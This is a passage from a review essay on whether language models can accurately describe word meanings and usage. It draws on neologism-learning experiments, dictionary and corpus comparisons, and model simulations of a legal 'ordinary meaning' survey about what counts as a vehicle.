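The questions also caused a problem, because most of them asked about the new word and then used it in a closing phrase from training, such as "Give me a ~wrong answer". A model that follows "~wrong" might therefore explain the word incorrectly, and Gemma's synonyms for it were "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro". In two other replies, Gemma described its own tone as friendly and helpful.

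Park, Ramamurthi and Terry repeated the exercise with two words and another small model, Mistral 7B, in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025). For a word used to request child-friendly answers, the model gave "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple". For a word used to request brevity, it gave "brief", "momentary", "fleeting" and "succinct". These are much better than "lack". Yet when the researchers asked for a description of child-friendly answers, the model sometimes produced invented words, "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily".

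Later researchers have included descriptions in the training. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, train a new word on both examples of its use and direct questions about it, such as whether a passage contains it. This may well give the model a better grasp of the word, but it no longer tests what a model can say after seeing only examples of use.

### When the examples are in the prompt

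A model with the examples in its prompt can check them, which a chatbot answering from memory can't do. The chatbot is like a native speaker who uses plurals but has never thought about how they work.

Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2025), in *Large Linguistic Models*, tested whether models can work out a sound rule from examples, as linguists do. They invented 30 small languages of 40 words each, each with a regular sound pattern, and put the words in the prompt. In one language, sounds like "f", "s" and "z" double between vowels, as in "affo", "amessi" and "pozzija". The model had to say which sounds change, what they become and where. The prompt listed the relevant sounds, so the main difficulty was saying where the change happens. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason step by step before answering, got this right for 63 percent of the languages, while the three other models stayed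 below 14 percent. One of them, Llama 3.1, proposed that the consonants double before any vowel, although the prompt included "hao", in which the "h" comes before a vowel and isn't doubled.

The o1 result is good evidence that a model can analyse language in its prompt, but poor evidence that it can describe the usage it learned in training.

Putting the examples in the prompt doesn't always help, either. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task than it did after training, and it essentially failed on the hidden cities. However, they did not let it reason step by step, and they had picked the tasks to show what training could do. When Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of a new word in the prompt, Gemma closed only 46 percent of the gap on average, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96 percent. Even a single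 sentence can mislead a model. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025), an ordinary Llama 3 8B was given a sentence in which "this food" did something to "the patient", with a placeholder for "revitalizes", and it defined the missing verb as "a type of food".

A model can also follow a rule it has picked up from its prompt without being able to state it. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave two OpenAI models a text-based test similar to Berko's wug test. The prompt contained invented nouns such as "mawg", whose plural was "mawgka". In one language, five of the nine nouns took "-ka" and the rest had endings of their own. The models then had to form plurals of new nouns and, at the end, explain how they had decided. Ma and Xu ran each model 15 times.

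GPT-4o put "-ka" on the new nouns 41.7 percent of the time, but it did not correctly identify "-ka" as the regular ending in any of its 15 runs. The reasoning model o3-mini used "-ka" 75.6 percent of the time and identified it as the regular ending in 10 runs. In a second experiment, on word order, o3-mini rejected nearly every test sentence. In many runs it explained that a sentence had to match one of the examples exactly, which accurately described how it had judged the sentences but was wrong about the language.

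People have the same difficulty. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), forty people learned an invented verb, "blorked", and only five could identify any meaning for it. Those five showed no sign of being better at extending the verb from active sentences to passive ones. But when there is a clear rule to find, stating it and using it may be more closely linked in people. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) used text games with hidden rules and compared how well players stated the rules with how efficiently they played. The correlation was .85 for people and .54 for models.

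A model could in principle work out a rule it has learned by generating examples and generalising from them. For example, a model that has learned to add 14 could write down its outputs for 1, 2 and 3, which are 15, 16 and 17, and infer the rule. A chatbot could likewise write its own sentences about backyard work and generalise from them, which would test the argument from scale more fairly than asking for a quick definition.

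### From taught patterns to ordinary words

Together, these experiments show that a model trained only on uses can sometimes say what the uses have in common, so this step of the argument from scale could work. But the argument requires models to do this dependably for words like "landscaping", whose uses follow a much less tidy pattern than the ones in these experiments.

Hewitt and colleagues gave Gemma 2,100 training examples for each word, each pairing an answer that showed the relevant trait with one that lacked it. Ordinary text doesn't provide such pairs. "Landscaping" appears in invoices, job adverts and complaints about neighbours, but writers don't usually add to a sentence about roof repairs that this isn't landscaping. Treutlein and colleagues concede that learning from realistic text could be harder because so much of it is irrelevant, though they say its variety might help.

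Many ordinary words also have more than one sense, and one of the researchers' tasks resembles this. They trained models on outputs that came sometimes from one function and sometimes from another, without naming either or hinting that there were two. The models learned to imitate the mixture almost perfectly, but when they had to pick out the two functions from a list of five, they did badly, though better than chance. A word with two senses is easier in one way, because it gives the model a name to attach them to. Even so, a model that uses both senses well may still describe them poorly.

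A function also has one right output for each input, while it is sometimes unclear whether the word "landscaping" applies. A good description of the word would include planting shrubs as a clear case and installing a sunken trampoline as a doubtful one. None of the taught patterns had such borderline cases, so the experiments can't show whether a model would report them or describe the pattern as if it had none.

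However, GPT-3.5 is old and Gemma 3 4B is small, so both are weak by current standards. GPT-4 already did better than GPT-3.5, and the best models of late 2026 might give much better descriptions in the same experiments.

A test of recent models on real words is less encouraging. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 new Korean words and dated each one to separate words that predate a model's training cutoff from newer ones. When 13 commercial models saw only the word, they correctly defined 34.7 percent of the older words on average. When they had to choose which of four words fitted a gap in a sentence, they were right 91.1 percent of the time. GPT-5.6, whose training data runs to February 2026, defined 57.5 percent of the older words and chose correctly for 97.8 percent. The models still chose correctly 85.9 percent of the time on words they couldn't define.

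This comparison doesn't clearly show that the models have learned usage they can't report, because writing a definition is harder than choosing among four options, and the researchers counted partly correct definitions as wrong. More importantly, the commercial models chose correctly 83.3 percent of the time for words newer than their training data. They can hardly have learned how to use those words in training, so most of their success must come from the sentence and the parts of the word. To show a gap between usage and description, researchers would have to teach a model a word with several senses and unclear boundaries, confirm that it uses the word as the examples did, and then ask what it means.

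## Definitions and usage claims checked against dictionaries and corpora

Researchers know the meaning of a word they invented, but judges ask about real words. Researchers check a model's claims about real words against dictionaries or a corpus, which is a searchable collection of text. A good match suggests that a claim is accurate. Whether the model does better than people also depends on how accurately people describe their own usage, and they are not very good at it.

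### The human standard

In 1975 the American linguist William Labov described speakers who insisted that they never used "anymore" to mean "nowadays" but then did so in conversation. Mouritsen adds that people are especially likely to disagree about common words, which tend to have the most senses, and that they overestimate how many others share their reading of a text. Describing a common word better than an ordinary speaker does is therefore a low standard, and a more demanding one is to describe it as well as a lexicographer (a writer of dictionaries) can with good evidence.

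Even lexicographers used to miss a lot. Many worked from files of quotations, and Mouritsen cites complaints that these editors often ignored common uses and gave too much space to rare ones. This is plausible, since someone reading a newspaper for interesting words is unlikely to copy out "he came back". In the 1980s John Sinclair's COBUILD project instead used a corpus to build a dictionary for learners of English. According to a handbook quoted in Flowerdew's *Data-driven learning* (2024), the editors chose which words to include by counting them in 7.3 million words of text.

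To see what counting adds, try to name the five nouns that most often come straight after "dark". Davies (2025), in *CORPORA AND AI / LLMs*, put questions like this to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were leading models at the time. He compared their answers with two corpora that he had built. COCA has a billion words of American English from a balance of genres, and iWeb has 14 billion words from web pages. These are Davies's figures for "dark":

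| Rank | COCA | iWeb | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | side (3,592) | side (37,992) | night |
| 2 | hair (3,043) | chocolate (35,898) | sky |
| 3 | matter (2,641) | knight (18,271) | room |
| 4 | eyes (2,043) | matter (17,355) | shadow |
| 5 | ages (1,126) | souls (15,058) | cloud |

GPT-4o's phrases are all good English, but none is among the five most frequent in either corpus. Davies suspects that people would make much the same mistake, though he didn't ask any. The two corpora also have different top fives, because many web pages are about Batman, chocolate and the video game *Dark Souls*. A claim about what usually follows "dark" can therefore be judged only against a particular collection of text.

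### Dictionary entries written by models

Lexicographers began testing ChatGPT in 2023. Robert Lew, one of the first, had it write entries in the style of COBUILD. *Towards Automated Lexicography* (Ide, Nohejl and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts assessed 15 of these entries and found the definitions comparable to those of human lexicographers. The sample was small, but larger tests also found that ChatGPT was best at writing definitions.

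Miloš Jakubíček and Michael Rundell used ChatGPT to generate 99 English dictionary entries and found the definitions correct and easy to read, but the rest of each entry was worse. Their slides, Lexical Computing's *The end of lexicography* (2023), rate ChatGPT as weak at dividing a word into senses and call its example sentences "appalling". To illustrate "fair", it offered "The garden was filled with fair flowers." It also tended to define one sense several times in different words, an error they call false polysemy. *The ROI of AI in lexicography*, which tested GPT-3.5 on a wider set of dictionary tasks, also found the results below the standard of human editors.

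This is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument from scale. If a model's definitions came from its command of usage, its examples of usage should have been at least as good as its definitions. The contrast isn't conclusive, because making up a sentence to illustrate a word is an odd task, and people do it badly too. The contrast also seems to have faded. Ide and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cai and others in which a system built on a language model wrote better example sentences than those in an Oxford dictionary.

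Language models' basic definitions are mostly accurate, at least in English. *Word Definitions from Large Language Models* (Pham, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT's definitions with those in three published dictionaries. A 2023 version of the paper examined the 50 words for which GPT-4's definition was furthest from Merriam-Webster's, where mistakes were most likely. GPT-3 recognised only 34 of these words. GPT-4 recognised 48, and when people checked its definitions, all but one matched the dictionary's main sense, though courts rarely need help with a word's main sense.

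Models do worse in smaller languages. Tuulik, Vainik and colleagues, in *Tähenduste seletamine leksikograafias*, had Estonian lexicographers judge descriptions of 60 words by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the lexicographers accepted the listed senses as correct in only 56 percent of cases. De Schryver (2025), in *Out-of-the-Box GPTs for Lexicography*, called ChatGPT-3.5's results "fantastic" for English and "fake" for Portuguese, and found that it failed for the Bantu languages he tried. This pattern can't show whether the definitions come from usage or from other definitions. The models saw far more English, so the pattern fits the argument from scale, but they also saw far more English dictionaries.

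Scores like these also depend on who gives them. The Estonian lexicographers' opinions varied, as did those of the three people who judged definitions of new Polish words for *NeoN* (2025). One of the three found no mistakes in the definitions by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, while the other two were stricter throughout.

Ide and colleagues, who were interested in Japanese dictionaries for learners, ran the most careful recent test. One of the researchers wrote reference definitions for 250 words, and a professional lexicographer corrected them. The team then had models define the same words after seeing five examples, and compared the results with Wiktionary, the volunteer-written online dictionary. They measured precision, the share of definitions that describe a sense in the reference; recall, the share of the reference's senses that the definitions cover; and distinctness, which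 falls when two definitions say nearly the same thing.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Wiktionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 92.1 | 87.4 | 72.3 |
| Recall | 93.5 | 98.4 | 94.8 |
| Distinctness | 93.3 | 86.2 | 80.7 |

GPT-5.5 did the scoring and was also one of the models scored, which is a possible conflict of interest. It gave Claude higher marks than itself on two of the three measures. In a trial on about a hundred words, its scores agreed with three people's scores at least as well overall as those people's scores agreed with one another.

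The comparison puts Wiktionary at a disadvantage. The researchers told the models to include only senses that most Japanese speakers would know, and followed the same rule when writing the reference definitions. Wiktionary's editors had no such instruction, so an accurate entry for an old or technical sense would have lowered Wiktionary's precision. The test also didn't include a professional dictionary, so we can't conclude from it that a model matches one. It does show that false polysemy is no longer a serious problem, at least in Japanese and with clear instructions.

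The problem was still common a year earlier in less controlled conditions. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek v3, to define English words, and matched the answers to WordNet, a database of words and their senses. When a model gave several definitions in reply to an ordinary question, it repeated a sense 57 percent of the time. WordNet is known for splitting senses very finely, so two definitions that match the same WordNet sense must be very close in meaning. The models were also more likely to leave out a rare sense than a common one, as ChatGPT did when it told Judge Newsom that a toboggan is a sled and didn't mention that it can also be a hat.

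Some of the trouble models have with word senses arises because dictionaries divide words differently. Ide and colleagues point out that one learner's dictionary gives "money" a single definition while another gives it several, and neither is wrong. Models do better when they are given a list of senses to choose from. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) had leading models read a word in a sentence and pick its sense from WordNet's list, which normally starts with the most common one. When the researchers shuffled the list, the models chose the same sense at least 93.8 percent of the time, so they weren't just picking whichever came first. Sorting sentences into senses without a list is much harder, and *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026) tested models on this task and concluded that the problem is still open.

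A court can therefore expect a model to do well at choosing between two known senses of "carry", but not at counting the word's senses.

### Frequencies, collocates and rare senses

Davies found a similar split in his tests of word frequency: models were much better at judging words they were given than at coming up with words themselves. In the part of *CORPORA AND AI / LLMs* on single words, he asked them to rank the adjectives in five sets of five, such as "similar", "silent", "sticky", "strenuous" and "scanty", from most to least frequent. GPT-4o got every set right, and Gemini made one mistake. A harder test used 25 adjectives from five frequency levels, from around the 10,000th most common word in COCA to around the 50,000th. GPT-4o's guesses were off by 0.72 of a level on average and Gemini's by 1.04. Random guessing would be off by 1.6, so both models had some knowledge of word frequency,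 but it was imprecise.

Then he asked GPT-4o for adjectives near the 50,000th place without supplying any, and it suggested "jovial", "menacing", "bland", "elusive" and "volatile". The last two are around 8,000th. Across all levels, its suggestions were nearly 19,000 places from the places it gave.

Phrases gave the same result. For 16 patterns like "dark" plus a noun, an average of 2.9 of GPT-4o's five suggestions were missing from the top five in both corpora. This scoring is harsh, because it counts a phrase in sixth place as a complete miss. But when Davies mixed GPT-4o's suggestions for "dark" with the iWeb phrases and asked GPT-4o to rank them, it put all five iWeb phrases above its own. With the COCA phrases, it moved "dark side", "dark matter" and "dark ages" to the top, but still ranked "dark hair" below "dark room". Gemini did worse, keeping its own "dark night" in first place and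 putting "dark matter", which is third in COCA, last of eight.

Davies concludes that the models are "quite good" at this kind of ranking, which seems right for GPT-4o but generous for Gemini. This would suggest that it is better to ask a model "Do people use 'landscaping' more often for planting shrubs or for building walls?" than "What does landscaping usually include?" However, Davies did not test questions about what a word covers, and the models he tested are old.

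The best evidence that models know usage better than people do comes from psychological research on how familiar words are. *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* reports a correlation of .70 between GPT's estimates of familiarity and how often German words appear in subtitles. For four sets of ratings by people, the correlations were between .17 and .65. However, the sets cover different words, and anyone's ratings will correlate less with frequency in a set that contains few rare words. Familiarity also isn't quite the same as frequency, since everybody knows what a toothbrush is but characters in films seldom mention one. When the standard is people's own sense of familiarity, *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* reports that GPT-4o's estimates matched people's ratings about as well as different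 groups' ratings match one another.

Davies was most impressed by the models' collocates, the words that tend to appear near a given word and so give a good idea of its meaning. He thought their lists were usually much better than the ones his own corpora produced, though he admits he was "almost secretly hoping" the models would fail. But he had to make that judgment using his own sense of which words belong together, and lexicographers turned to corpora because they didn't trust that sense. The models' lists may be better, since raw counts turn up a lot of uninteresting neighbours, or they may just be closer to what an expert expects.

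In a 2023 article, Phoebe Lin found that ChatGPT couldn't do a collocation analysis at all. Kelvin Lee, in *Generative AI in corpus linguistics*, contrasts this with Davies's better results and attributes the difference to how fast the models were improving. GPT-4o was also inconsistent. When Davies asked it on two days for the 20 most common words beginning with "spri", only 12 words were on both lists. He also warns that a model asked for concordance lines, which show a word in its surroundings, will make them up.

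The frequency of a sense can affect how a model reads a word, as well as how it defines it. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) looked at "may" and "must", each of which has a common sense and a rarer one. Pythia, an older open model, scored 99 percent when "may" expressed a possibility, as in "it may rain", and 98 percent when "must" expressed an obligation. It scored only 27 percent when "may" expressed permission and 19 percent when "must" expressed an inference, as in "she must be tired". The link between frequency and accuracy disappeared when the surrounding text gave enough clues to the sense, but a question like "What does 'may' mean?" gives no such clues.

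There is less evidence about connotation, which decided the case about "grooming" a student. Dictionaries record some connotations with labels such as "informal" or "offensive", and Jakubíček and Rundell thought ChatGPT's labels were mostly good.

### Reciting what others have written

Most of these tests measure whether an answer is right but can't show where it came from. For example, a model that gives a good definition of "landscaping" may have memorized it from a dictionary.

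Davies found that GPT-4o and Gemini were good at guessing the decade in which "battleship", "spacesuit" and "supercomputer" became common, and worse with "corny", "upped" and "lifestyle". He argues that both groups should have been equally easy if the models had learned the dates from how often writers used the words in each decade. He thinks they relied on statements such as "battleships began to be used in the 1890s". Another possibility is that words for new inventions arrive more suddenly and leave a clearer trace in the text. But the models also listed "turntable", "thermos" and "tracksuit" as typical of the 1960s and 1970s, and in Davies's historical corpus these words are no more common in those decades than later. The models seem to have listed words for things associated with the period, whether or not the words were especially common then.

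Cases where reference books are wrong about usage are the most informative, because a model that recites the books will give a different answer from one that has generalised from usage. When Davies asked about "accustomed to" followed by a verb, he got "simplistic 'grammar book' answers" that didn't agree with the corpus. Few people have written about this narrow question. On popular questions, the books and usage agree more often, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model learned from.

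ELQA is a collection of questions about English that learners and others asked on two online forums, such as whether to write "in", "on" or "at" before a date. Shabnam Behzad and colleagues had people compare other users' answers with ones from GPT-3. According to Schneider and Anastasopoulos, the best version of GPT-3 was very fluent and often accurate, but in some cases less accurate than the highest-rated human answer. That is a respectable result for such an old model, since the best answer on a forum is much better than most speakers could write. Nobody had rerun the comparison with the latest models when Schneider and Anastasopoulos wrote, and a rerun would be hard to interpret, because the forum pages are public and newer models have probably trained on them.

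Models don't seem to copy definitions word for word. Pham and colleagues found that published dictionaries resemble one another in wording more than ChatGPT's definitions resemble theirs. This may be due as much to dictionaries copying one another as to how ChatGPT writes definitions. Mouritsen quotes a historian of lexicography who describes the trade as a series of successful "acts of piracy". ChatGPT could still be borrowing definitions from dictionaries and paraphrasing them.

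In work by Ide and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the false claim that the Japanese word for "big" can describe someone who doesn't worry about small things. Japanese describes such a person as having a "broad heart", and the researchers suspect that Claude mixed up "big" and "broad". Claude can hardly have copied this mistake from a dictionary, so it apparently worked out the meaning itself.

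If a model's developers have published its training text, researchers can search that text for the model's answer. OLMo's developers have done so, and they offer a tool, OLMoTrace, that finds passages in the training text matching the model's output word for word. A long match is good evidence of copying. A short match may be a coincidence, because there are few ways to word a simple definition such as "a puppy is a young dog". Finding no match means little, because a model can reword text from its training.

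A cleaner experiment would be to delete every definition and discussion of a few hundred words from the training text and train a second model on the rest. If it defined the words as well as the first model, its definitions would have to come from usage. This would be expensive for a large model, and somebody would have to find all the discussions. Fine-tuning a model on invented words is a cheaper substitute, but it only covers words with a few hundred tidy examples.

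New words seem to offer an easier solution, because the model can't have seen a dictionary entry for them. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,785 Korean words that first appeared in online news between 2020 and 2024. GPT-5.4's definitions scored 7.5 out of 10 on average when the model saw only the word, and 8.7 when it also saw a sentence containing the word. Another model, Gemini, scored the definitions. An expert who checked 250 of them was slightly harsher but mostly agreed. Without the example sentence, all the models tended to do worse on newer words.

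A model can't have learned either the explanation or the usage of a word newer than its training text, as with the newest words in Kim and colleagues' Korean test. The argument from scale instead requires a word that people had used often but nobody had yet explained, and such words are rare. Lee and colleagues found 516 of their words by looking for phrases like "a neologism called x", which journalists write when they are about to explain one.

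Using rare words partly avoids this problem. *MORFES* (2026), a test of Greek word endings, assumes that models are less likely to have memorised the forms of rarer words. It uses rare words rather than invented ones because models given an invented word tend to use the ending of a familiar word that looks like it. By the same reasoning, a test of meaning would work better with an unusual phrase such as "physically restrained", for which Newsom knew of no dictionary entry. But courts had argued publicly about that phrase for years, so models may still have seen its meaning discussed.

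### Working from text instead of memory

Recitation is no longer a concern if the model or the judge works from text that anyone can inspect. Gries would measure meaning with embeddings instead of chatbots. Embeddings are lists of numbers that reflect which words each word tends to appear with. The usual way to compare two of them is to calculate their cosine by multiplying the numbers pair by pair, adding up the results, and dividing by the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squares. The cosine is 1 for words with the same profile and 0 for words whose profiles have nothing in common.

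Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, one for how often the word appears in sentences about soil and one for how often it appears in sentences about play. Let "landscaping" be (4, 1), "patio" (3, 1) and "trampoline" (1, 3). For "landscaping" and "patio", the sum of the products is 4 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 13, and the lengths are √17 and √10, so the cosine is 13 ÷ 13.04, which is almost 1. For "landscaping" and "trampoline", it is 7 ÷ 13.04, which is about .54. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such clear labels, but the calculation is the same.

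Gries argues that this method is easier to replicate than asking a chatbot, and cheaper and quicker for courts to adopt than current practice. Anyone with the same embeddings gets the same .54, whereas ChatGPT gave Lee and Egbert three different kinds of answer about the trampoline. The method can also be matched to the date of a law, which a chatbot has no setting for. Gries demonstrates it with one set of embeddings from the 2014 web and another from 1950s American English, so a judge reading a 1955 statute could use the second.

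A high cosine shows only that two words appear in similar contexts. "Lawyer" and "client" do, but a client is not a kind of lawyer. Gries's plan of comparing a case with the typical features of a category helps with this problem. Embeddings of this type also usually give each word a single list of numbers, so the sled and cap senses of "toboggan" would share one list. Someone still has to decide whether .54 is high enough for an insurance policy, because no calculation can choose the cut-off.

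The alternative is to give a model data from a corpus. In *Why not just use AI instead of corpora?* (2026), Davies advises people to get lists of words or phrases from a corpus rather than from a model, and then have the model explain them. His site now works this way, according to his *Integrating AI / LLMs into English-Corpora.org*. The corpus software counts the words and phrases and sends its phrase lists or concordance lines to a model, which groups and interprets them. The user sees the original results next to the model's comments. Davies runs the site, so he has an interest in the answer, but his test results support the advice. So do the Korean results, in which all nine models that Lee and colleagues tested wrote better definitions when given even one real sentence.

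A model can still misread what it is given. Kelvin Lee's review describes a 2024 study in which Niall Curry and colleagues asked ChatGPT to find the questions in a set of texts, and it created some by adding question marks to statements. Today's models read much more accurately, and a simple program can catch this kind of error by checking that every sentence a model quotes is in the corpus. A judge could also have a person re-sort a sample of the sentences without seeing the model's labels. Neither check is possible when a model answers from memory.

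Someone would still have to choose the corpus, and the choice can change the result. The second most common noun after "dark" is "hair" in one of Davies's corpora and "chocolate" in the other. Counts from either corpus can also differ from what people say in surveys about what a word covers.

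## Model judgments compared with surveys of speakers

Asking people is the most direct way to find out whether they count a canoe as a vehicle. They can say yes or no without defining the word, even if no one has written about canoes. If a court wants to know how ordinary speakers understand a word, it makes sense to check a model's answers against a survey.

### What people count as a vehicle

Two attempts to compare the judgments of OpenAI's models with those of speakers used the same survey, from Kevin Tobia's *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020). Tobia designed the survey to test dictionaries and corpora. He asked one group plain questions about a list of objects, such as "Is a car a vehicle?" A second group saw a dictionary definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something". A third saw corpus data, including a list of words that often appear near "vehicle", such as "electric",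 "motor" and "plug-in". For the second and third groups, he replaced "vehicle" with an invented word, "ailac", so that they had to rely on the definition or the data rather than on what they already knew.

People given the definition counted more things as vehicles than people asked the plain question did, and people given the corpus data counted fewer. Those with the definition often included roller skates and baby carriers, which most people don't, while those with the corpus data tended to leave out bicycles and airplanes. Tobia also tested 96 American judges. About 81 percent of those with the corpus data said an airplane is not a vehicle, although most judges who answered the plain question said it is.

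Tobia's explanation is that definitions cover a word's full range while corpora mostly show typical cases, since writers who say "vehicle" usually mean a car. He tested this by having other people rate whether each of ten objects was a "prototypical" vehicle and whether it was "technically" one. The corpus group's answers correlated .93 with the "prototypical" ratings, and the dictionary group's correlated .95 with the "technically" ratings. The answers of people who were simply asked whether each object was a vehicle also correlated with the "technically" ratings, at .99, so people seem to apply the word broadly when asked this way.

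If the majority's plain answer counts as correct, members of the public were wrong about "vehicle" 34 percent of the time when given the definition and 33 percent when given the corpus data. A real judge would do better, because a judge who looks up "vehicle" already knows the word, and Tobia warns that his figures don't estimate how often judges go wrong in practice. Lee and Mouritsen, who support using corpora in court, reply that the corpus part of the experiment was badly designed. They also argue that a survey gives no privileged access to what speakers know about their language. No other method does either, but a survey at least records what speakers say.

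The survey also found a lot of disagreement. About half of the members of the public surveyed said that a canoe is a vehicle, and so did about half of the law students and judges. In cases like this, there may be no single ordinary meaning for a model to get right.

Tobia's largest survey experiment had 2,835 participants, but he divided them among ten words and four methods, which left about 70 people for each combination. The percentages for "vehicle" that later researchers compare with GPT's are all multiples of 1/73, so they evidently come from 73 people. With so few people, a result of 50 percent could easily be off by 11 points in either direction. Five of the 73 said that a vehicle is not a vehicle, and Tobia suspects that such people were answering carelessly.

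### Asking one model a hundred times

In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Tobia's question about 25 objects, 100 times for each object. They used the share of yes answers to estimate the share of people who would say yes. They chose GPT-3.5 over the more accurate GPT-4 because they feared that GPT-4 would give the majority's answer every time and hide the minority's.

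GPT-3.5 turned out to have this fault too. These are some of the results:

| Object | People who said yes | GPT-3.5's yeses |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 97% | 100% |
| Airplane | 74% | 100% |
| Bicycle | 67% | 100% |
| Electric wheelchair | 51% | over 85% |
| Toy car | 30% | over 85% |
| Drone | 19% | over 85% |
| Zip line | 10% | 0% |
| Crutches | 5% | 0% |

Several of these are poor estimates of how many people would say yes. They look better if a judge only wants to know what the majority thinks. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer all 100 times for 14 of the 25 objects, and for each of those objects its answer matched the majority's. It clearly disagreed with the majority on toy cars and drones. A person picked at random from the survey would disagree with the majority on about one object in five. So even this old model may have matched the majority about as often as a single person would, though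 anyone who took its certainty about bicycles to mean that people agree would have been misled.

Engel and McAdams then tried three other prompts. The first required GPT-3.5 to define "vehicle" before classifying the object. It wrote sensible definitions, such as "a movable object designed to transport people or goods", but its classifications became slightly more extreme. In the second, they told it that 2,835 people had answered the question and asked what percentage had said yes. Its estimates varied so much between runs that the averages for nearly all the objects were near the middle. The third was the same except that GPT-3.5 had to choose from seven phrases, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all". This came closest to the survey, although the model still overestimated how many people would count toy cars, drones and roller skates.

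### Simulating the survey

Kruse (2026), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, reports a closer match using GPT-4o, a newer model. Kruse picks ten traits that might affect someone's answer, such as age, education and whether they own a vehicle. He estimates how common each trait is among workers on Mechanical Turk, the Amazon website where Tobia found his participants, and generates 2,835 imaginary workers to match. He sorts them into groups of 25 similar people. GPT-4o gets a description of each group and predicts, on a similar seven-point scale, how many of its members would call each object a vehicle. Kruse repeats the predictions 50 times and averages them.

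Engel, McAdams and Kruse all measure the match with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two lists of numbers, here the survey's 25 percentages and the model's. A researcher picks a threshold, such as 50 percent, and counts how many numbers on each list fall below it. In the survey, 11 of the 25 percentages are below 50. If nine of the model's are, the gap is 2 out of 25. The researcher repeats this for every threshold and takes the largest gap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both lists came from the same source, and by convention a value below .05 counts as evidence of a real difference.

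Engel and McAdams's first three prompts gave p-values between .0018 and .0054, so the model's percentages clearly differed from people's. The fourth prompt gave a p-value of .28. Kruse's simulation gave .915, which is the p-value for two lists of 25 whose largest gap is 4 out of 25.

A p-value of .915 means the test found no evidence of a difference, but it does not prove that the two lists are equivalent. With only 25 numbers in each list, the largest gap has to reach 10 out of 25 before the p-value falls below .05. Suppose a model put only two objects below 50 percent, where people put 11, and so predicted that most people count strollers, pogo sticks and zip lines as vehicles. It could still pass the test if the gap were no larger at any other threshold.

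The test result also doesn't depend on which object each number belongs to. If a model's predictions were the survey's percentages with those for trucks and crutches swapped, those for cars and baby carriers swapped, and so on, the p-value would be 1, because the 25 numbers would still be the same as the survey's. Kruse's chart shows that his model's predictions were close to the survey's percentages for nearly every object, which is much better evidence for his method than the p-value.

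To show that a model and a survey agree, a researcher should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say 10 percentage points for any object, and then show that the real differences are smaller. This would be hard with Tobia's survey, because some of its percentages could be off by more than 10 points. Engel and McAdams acknowledge that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there isn't one. Kruse is less cautious, and concludes that models could serve as "a functionally equivalent method to human surveys", at least for current, everyday language.

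The simulation is also less realistic than the figure of 2,835 suggests. GPT-4o made predictions for about 113 groups, not for individuals, and the real percentages came from only 73 people. Kruse hinted to the model that people vary in how much attention they pay to online surveys. This may well have improved the match, since some of the real participants were careless, but predicting careless answers is unrelated to the meaning of "vehicle". Because Kruse used a newer model as well as imaginary people, we can't tell which change helped.

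### Had the model seen the answers?

Tobia's results had been public for years before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the model may have been repeating them from its training data. Kruse replies that if so, Engel and McAdams should have matched the results more closely than Kruse did, because they asked for the overall percentages, which Tobia published. Kruse asked about groups of people whose individual answers and detailed traits are not public.

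This argument is reasonable but not strong. Engel and McAdams used an older model, which may have memorized less. A model that has partly memorized the overall percentages could also draw on them when it predicts a group's answers. Kruse accepts that he can't rule this out entirely. Testing the method on a survey conducted after the model's training ended would be more convincing.

Kruse also responds to the objection that models make things up. He argues that this happens mainly when a model has little information about a subject, and that the training text contains plenty about how people understand everyday words. He acknowledges the complaint that a model's answers vary, but says that averaging thousands of them produces a stable result. He has built a website, the Ordinary Meaning Bot, where users can't change the prompt or the settings, so lawyers can't try different wordings until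 they get an answer that suits their client.

These measures should make the answers consistent, but Kruse tests only "vehicle", so his results don't show whether the answers are right for other words. Tobia's survey covered nine others, including "weapon", "furniture" and "food", so the obvious next step is to run the same procedure on those without adjusting it. Kruse admits that nobody can explain exactly how GPT-4o reaches its predictions, but he thinks all that matters is whether models do better than judges' intuitions, dictionaries and corpora. That seems the right standard for a court choosing among imperfect tools, although applying it requires knowing how accurate the model is on the word in dispute.

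### How many people a model is worth

Supporters of the argument from scale sometimes suggest that models know words better than people do. *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Trott, 2024) offers a way to test this. Psychologists often ask many people to rate words, for example on how concrete their meanings are, and use the average rating as the standard. Trott's "number needed to beat" is how many people a researcher would need for their average to come as close to that standard as the model's ratings do.

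Suppose that one person's ratings typically correlate .60 with the average of a very large crowd. If people's errors are independent, the average of two people's ratings will correlate about .73 with the crowd's average, three people's about .79, and four people's about .83. A model whose ratings correlate .80 would track the crowd's average more closely than three people's combined ratings do, but less closely than four people's. These figures are invented, but they show that a correlation as high as .80 may mean only that a model does about as well as a few people.

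Trott tested GPT-4 on four sets of ratings of English words and measured how many people's combined ratings were needed to match the quality of GPT-4's. GPT-4 did better than a single person on every set, but the number of people needed varied a lot with the task and in some cases was only about two.

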